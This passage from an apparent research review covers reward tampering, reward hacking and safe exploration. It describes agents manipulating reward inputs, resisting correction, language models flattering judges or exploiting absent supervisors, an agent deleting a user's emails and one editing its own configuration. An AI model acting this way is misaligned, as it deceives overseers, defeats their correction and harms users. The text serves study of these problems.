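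The agent could also manipulate its error estimates. A learning-progress agent compares its current errors with earlier ones, and the box affects both, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent measures its gains against a fixed prior that the box can't change. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, for example, measures progress as the drop between two averages of about 25 errors each, taken 15 visits apart. Suppose the box shows static with an error of 1 for 40 visits, then a blank screen with an error of 0. If both belong to the same region, measured progress climbs to 0.6 although the agent has learned nothing useful.

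As with forgetting and relearning, the agent could keep gaining reward from this trick only if it were rewarded for absolute progress. Splitting the region would also limit the gain, because the agent would then compare static only with static. But if the agent could write to its own memory, it could raise the stored errors without using the box.

These weaknesses follow from the formulas, but an agent would still have to discover them. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot looked only one action ahead, so it could not have planned to spend 40 visits on static for a later reward, although a more capable planner could.

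### A diagram of the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. A simplified version for the diamond world has three paths from an action to the reward:

action → diamonds and rocks → reward

action → reward function → reward

action → camera image → reward

An agent can have a reward-based incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path like these. The designers want the agent to use the first path. The second allows it to tamper with the reward function, and the third with the function's input. Removing a path removes the corresponding incentive, however capable the agent becomes. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing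 by changing its reward function.

One way to remove the second path is to judge future plans by the current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber. A standard agent plans to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force then. An agent planning at time k would instead maximise the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose the agent can bring one diamond, worth 1, and three rocks, worth −1 each, to the goal area. Bringing only the diamond gives a reward of 1 per step. If the agent first changed the value of a rock to 1, bringing all four objects would give 4 per step under the new reward function. Under the current function, the same plan is worth 1 − 3 = −2 per step, so the agent has no reason to make the change.

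This works against the designers if the current function is wrong. In another version of the grid, the function at first rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent can have it corrected by walking past the user. The agent can also step on tiles that change the value of each object. The best plan depends on how the agent treats future changes to its reward function:

| How the agent plans | Best plan |
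|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | Set both values to 1 and collect everything |
| Uses the current function and expects later changes to affect its behaviour | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores later changes | Pass the user and collect diamonds |

The agent in the second row resists correction because it predicts that a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks, which is a loss under its current function. The agent in the third row plans as if it will always follow its current function, so it has no reason to avoid the user.

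Ignoring later changes to the reward function has drawbacks too. The agent may carry rocks into the goal area and then, after the function is corrected, carry them out again. It also won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage. The agent is indifferent to changes only if the reward function affects nothing else relevant to its objective. If people could read the function and used it to decide whether to cooperate, the agent might have an incentive to change it to influence them.

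Another remedy is for the agent to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward function that the user has in mind. If its task were to collect objects, such an agent would visit the user early to find out which ones to collect. But if the agent is wrong about how feedback relates to the user's wishes, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

Judging plans by the current function doesn't address the third path, because the current function would still reward the picture taped to the lens. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that remembers taping up the picture would then know that it hasn't gained a diamond. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one faces simpler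 dangers, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. This reply is reasonable for accidental errors, but less reassuring if the agent can influence how its model learns, because it could then gain utility by making the model wrong.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever the floor is clean. The robot might conclude that its goal is a clean floor or the reward signal itself. The table shows the reward each hypothesis predicts.

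| What happens | If the goal is a clean floor | If the goal is the signal | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is clean and the person presses the button | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The floor is dirty and nobody presses the button | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is dirty and the robot presses the button | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward that arrives always matches the signal. If the robot presses the button as an experiment, the result is evidence against the first hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of its reward. They discuss several ways to avoid this, including agents that plan only for the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, but they have concerns about all of them.

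An article republished by The Decoder goes further, arguing that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". That conclusion holds only if the agent has an incentive to control the reward, can overpower anyone who might take the reward away, and expects to gain by doing so.

The main objection is that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Alexander Turner made this case in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many training methods, the reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the policy, and the policy may never observe it. A robot rewarded for clean floors may learn to move towards dirt. If it never presses its reward button during training, the algorithm never reinforces pressing it. If the chance of pressing the button is one in a billion per episode,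 the chance of pressing it at least once in a million episodes is about 0.1%.

A defender of Cohen and colleagues' argument can reply that an agent may learn from its rewards what counts as success and then pursue success. In practice this would amount to pursuing reward, whatever the agent's ultimate reason. But an agent might instead use rewards only to learn how the world works, without changing what it cares about.

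The objection is a good reason not to infer an agent's goals from its training method alone. It is much weaker for an agent that explicitly plans to maximise predicted reward, such as Ring and Orseau's. It also doesn't rule out tampering by agents that don't plan this way. If a policy presses the button once by accident and receives a reward, an ordinary update makes it more likely to press the button again.

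### Gridworlds for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. Some of these worlds have an observed reward and a separate hidden score for what the designers wanted:

- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket can make all of them look watered.
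- In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it.
- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile.

Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves in every world. They saw a text version of the grid and a list of possible moves, but the prompts didn't mention the goal or the reward. Some of the average results were:

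| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret these results as evidence that models exploit rewards even without training on the task. The evidence is weak, because a model that doesn't know the goal can fail without trying to exploit anything. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped back and forth, but its observed reward was lower than its hidden score. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

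High scores can be misleading too. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.27. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the "I" tile, which stands for interruption, for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, and none had a gap between observed reward and hidden score as large as those that appeared after training. After training in Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. The largest model's runs in these two worlds stopped before training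 had fully settled, so its final gaps could differ.

The models found an easy source of reward before they tried the intended behaviour. In Boat Race they never sampled a policy that completed laps, so training had nothing better to reinforce. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it, and neither a longer history nor credit for individual steps helped. These results fit Turner's account, since a policy can learn to exploit a reward without having reward as its goal.

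### Pleasing a judge

A model in training can also exploit a language model that judges its outputs. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to simulate computer environments, for instance by predicting what a terminal will display after a command. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the reward was the sum of the ratings. The simulator learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

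The Qwen Team used three countermeasures. The judge saw only the prediction, without the reasoning that preceded it. Where the correct output was fully determined, the judge required an exact match, so praise didn't help. For some tasks, a program also checked the prediction and gave 0 or 25 points. Praise can't influence this check, but the team combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are the weights, praise that raised every rating by one point would add 4.5 to the reward, while failing the program's check would subtract only 2.5. The team's examples of self-praise show that a model can learn this behaviour, but the team doesn't report how often it occurred.

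Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, measured how common such habits can become. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. In each task, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

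As with models that grade their own answers, the reward rose while quality on a separate benchmark eventually fell. Baldo and colleagues then added a language model that read a sample of responses every five steps and wrote penalties for habits the reward seemed to encourage. A judge applied these penalties to every response.

| Task | Best score, reward alone | Final score, reward alone | Final score, with penalties |
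|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

With penalties, the final scores were higher than the best scores from the reward alone. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found did not prevent the problem. The penalties also depend on another model detecting each habit, so an undetected one can still spread.

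In all these experiments, models learned to exploit a scorer through repeated training, without necessarily understanding how it worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents had carried out an attack, apparently mainly to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

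## Safety of agents that explore and choose goals for themselves

An agent can do harm without tampering with its reward. It has to try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects, and some of those effects are permanent. If the agent also chooses its own goals, its designers may not know in advance what it will learn to do.

### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

The first danger is that exploration can cause lasting damage. Restarts hid this danger in most of the experiments described so far. When an agent loses a game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, another game begins, and on the simulated island the software restored every object each hour. The RND agent that kept jumping over a moving skull risked only a lost game. A real robot that sought out rare and dangerous moments might break on its first attempt.

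Much of the theory makes a similar assumption, called ergodicity: from any state, the agent can get to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without it. They consider agents that meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent must satisfy

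V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

Here h_t is the agent's history up to time t, V^π is the value of continuing with its own policy, and V* is the value of the best policy from that point on. Both values cover only what happens from time t on, so the standard doesn't penalize past mistakes. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing meets the standard, because both values are zero.

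The theorem covers any event E, such as the agent's destruction, and assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. If an agent meets the standard, then with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has that power. An agent that meets the standard therefore ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

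The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous plan five times and never tries it again.
2. Some other possible environment has behaved identically so far, but would give maximal reward forever after a sixth attempt.
3. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and only a sixth attempt can tell the two apart. It must therefore try again eventually, and the same argument then applies to the seventh attempt.
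4. If each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The assumption about maximal reward matters in step 2 because an agent that already had maximal reward would gain nothing from a sixth attempt. But even without the assumption, the three best-known agents that are optimal in this sense, or in a weaker sense that averages over time, explore enough to end the same way. Two of them explore to gain information, and information gain does not reflect whether the agent could recover afterwards.

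The theorem doesn't specify how soon the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. It also applies only when the environment never restarts and the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that trains for a month, or that knows enough to dismiss the promise of a sixth attempt, can avoid this outcome. Incapacity is also sometimes harmless, since a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself. But the theorem shows that designers can't require an agent to eventually become optimal in every environment and also expect it to explore safely.

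An agent can give up optimality by weighing what it might lose by exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 at first but may begin to give 1 at some unknown time, with a prior probability of one half that it never will. With γ = 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and will never discover the change if the risky action begins to give 1 at step 101.

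### Caution, safe regions and a mentor

Pessimistic methods make an agent compare options by their worst plausible results instead of their average results. Suppose an unknown path has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, while a known path earns 3. The unknown path is worth 4.5 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. A pessimistic agent takes the known path, but it may also pass up many options that would have been safe.

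Other methods keep the agent inside a safe region by allowing only actions that will probably let it return to its current state, or that lead to states similar to ones it has already seen. This works as long as the agent can judge, before trying an action, how similar the resulting state will be and how likely it is to be able to return.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a person. Their agent, Mentee, asks the mentor to choose the next actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise maximises the reward it expects. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of asking falls to zero. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would. The guarantee doesn't cover the times when Mentee acts alone, and a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap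 then.

Cohen and colleagues accept that if the mentor can recognise danger, it is better to let the agent explore by itself and have the mentor veto dangerous actions. In a complex environment, however, a mentor may avoid a disastrous series of actions only because they are unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as disastrous.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 on 75% of steps, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than the three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

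This is good evidence that occasional guidance from a reliable mentor can replace dangerous exploration. But the designers supplied the mentor's knowledge of the traps, and the comparison didn't include pessimistic agents or agents confined to safe regions.

### Goals that are hard to foresee

A mentor can warn an agent about known traps, but not as easily about goals that nobody has thought of. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that this is a distinct safety problem for open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable.

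Their definition of novelty compares an observer's errors on two later products of the system. Let M_t be what the observer knows at time t, and A_t′ a product from a later time t′. Then there is always some still later product A_t* for which the average error L is larger:

E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

Suppose an inspector studies a system's first 100 inventions and then stops. Some invention after the 150th will surprise her more than the 150th does, so her approval of the system may not apply to later inventions. Learnability means that she would have predicted the 200th invention better after studying 150 than after studying 100. This is a good reason to inspect the system repeatedly, although her predictions may improve too slowly to prevent harm.

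A system that kept composing new kinds of melody could satisfy the conditions of novelty and learnability without ever hurting anyone, so continued surprise doesn't imply danger. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that these two conditions alone don't imply a loss of alignment. They also argue that a fixed reward makes behaviour easier to foresee. This is true only up to a point, since the larger language models trained in Boat Race had a fixed reward and still stepped back and forth instead of completing laps.

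Their real cases involve OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after the software shortened the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. This agent had lost a limit on its task rather than chosen a new goal. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed only two weeks later. The second case is closer to the concern about self-chosen goals, but they cite only one report of it.

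### Changing skills and changing values

The two OpenClaw cases suggest a distinction between what an agent practises and what it treats as success. If the agent at the keypad moves from lighting four lamps to lighting seven, its skills change, but success still depends on how many lamps are lit. Designers can track changes in what an agent practises by recording which goals it attempts, but these changes can still be dangerous. An agent allowed to practise any computer task could become good at breaking into accounts, even if it never does so without being asked.

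An agent's values drift when the standard it uses to judge success changes. This can happen when a language model judges its own answers, because training also alters the judge. Designers can check for drift by scoring the same stored episodes with the old and new versions of the standard. If an attempt that lit three lamps fails under the old version but passes under the new one, the standard has changed.

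Rescoring can't detect that an agent has learned to pursue a different goal if its reward function stays the same. Sheth and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who crave sugar. The difference may appear only in situations where the learned goal conflicts with the rewarded one.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a coding agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature for itself and writes it into its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps those that can still edit code, including many that are not the best so far. The system was tested on two sets of programming problems. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench was 50.0%, up from 20.0% at the start, and the rate on Polyglot had more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%.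 The new features included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs.

The agents chose these changes, but their underlying language models stayed frozen and the tests stayed the same. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how values would change in an agent that could also retrain its own model, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that open-ended learning brings severe alignment problems of its own.

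### Rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They argue that a human judge who rates an action before seeing its consequences limits what an agent can discover, because the judge may not appreciate a better strategy. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences. A person's report that a cake tasted good is grounded, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe.

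A single signal would make a poor guide for a general assistant, so they propose a reward function that combines many signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might be

r = w₁ · steps + w₂ · sleep − w₃ · resting heart rate

The agent learns to raise r, while a second process adjusts the weights to raise the user's satisfaction. If the user reports exhaustion, for example, w₁ might fall and w₂ rise. This arrangement has the same two levels as the learned rewards described earlier, with the user's feedback as the outer measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning in this way.

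In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton expect that agents that learn from experience will notice when they cause distress, and that people will be able to correct a bad reward function step by step before it does great damage. They add that physical experiments take time, which might slow AI self-improvement. They concede that autonomous agents would give people fewer opportunities to intervene and might be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

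Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but disagrees that the proposal would make it safe. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction could pressure the user into saying they are satisfied. The second process can't prevent this by adjusting the weights if every possible setting rewards something dangerous.

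Byrnes adds a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward function. An agent that plans ahead judges each plan by a learned estimate of the plan's value, and this estimate can be wrong in new situations. The actual reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. If the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its reward function, the correction comes too late.

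The disagreement is largely about whether people can keep correcting the agent. Byrnes accepts that switching an agent off, changing its reward and trying again works today, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. His examples make a strong case that user feedback alone is not enough for such an agent, but they don't prove that every reward function of this form would be dangerous. He thinks a solution probably exists, although nobody has one yet.

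A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an agent that exploits its rewards may produce papers and programs that only look good, so developers would have to solve the problem to make agents more capable. Byrnes replied that people could withhold the reward until they were sure a project had succeeded. That could make an agent profitable without making it safe, because withholding the reward would stop working once the agent could seize control of it.

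Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that much research remains. Sutton, who replied to Byrnes on X, has elsewhere questioned how much control people should want. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that people need not presume it would be catastrophic to let AI set its own goals. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he asked whether any values are universal and said that change should be voluntary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his view that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. These arguments concern who should decide an AI's goals and don't explain how the proposed reward would prevent an agent from coercing its user.

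### What designers can hold fixed

Even an agent with a lot of freedom works within limits that its designers set. They can restrict the goals it may choose, as in Little-Zoo, where MAGELLAN selected from a supplied list. Such a list controls what the agent practises but not its side effects, as shown by the assistant that stood on a bystander's goal while helping someone else. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents' code but not the procedure that selected which agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues didn't test what would happen without that restriction.

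Fixed success tests have the best experimental support. Language models trained on real program tests did not collapse into short, repetitive answers, as models trained on confidence rewards did. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof checker. But an exact test can still measure the wrong thing, and many goals, such as a user's wellbeing, have no exact test.

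Designers can also limit the environment, with mixed results. Restarts make many mistakes recoverable, and a simulator lets a driving agent crash without hurting anyone. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated area of a computer, but the agents' improved scores are not evidence that the sandbox was secure. In the island simulation, some early agents read the simulator's source code until the researchers blocked access. Belikov has proposed limits on energy but has not yet reported a test of them.

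A held-out measure, on which the agent never trains, is good at revealing failures. When agents were trained on rewards from majority voting, for example, held-out accuracy fell while the rewards kept rising. The measure loses this value if designers repeatedly use it to select the best agents. If 80 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and attempt 100 problems, the best will typically score about 62% by luck, so an unbiased estimate of its success rate requires new problems. Zhang and colleagues report that their agents' improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks, which suggests that the improvements were not entirely due to luck.

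Finally, designers decide when training stops. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, stopping at the best point would have avoided the later decline, although adding penalties did better still. The researchers needed a measure other than the reward to find that point. Stopping can prevent a gradual decline, but it can't reverse a harmful action the agent has already taken. An agent that no longer learns also can't adapt when the world changes, as Silver and Sutton emphasise.
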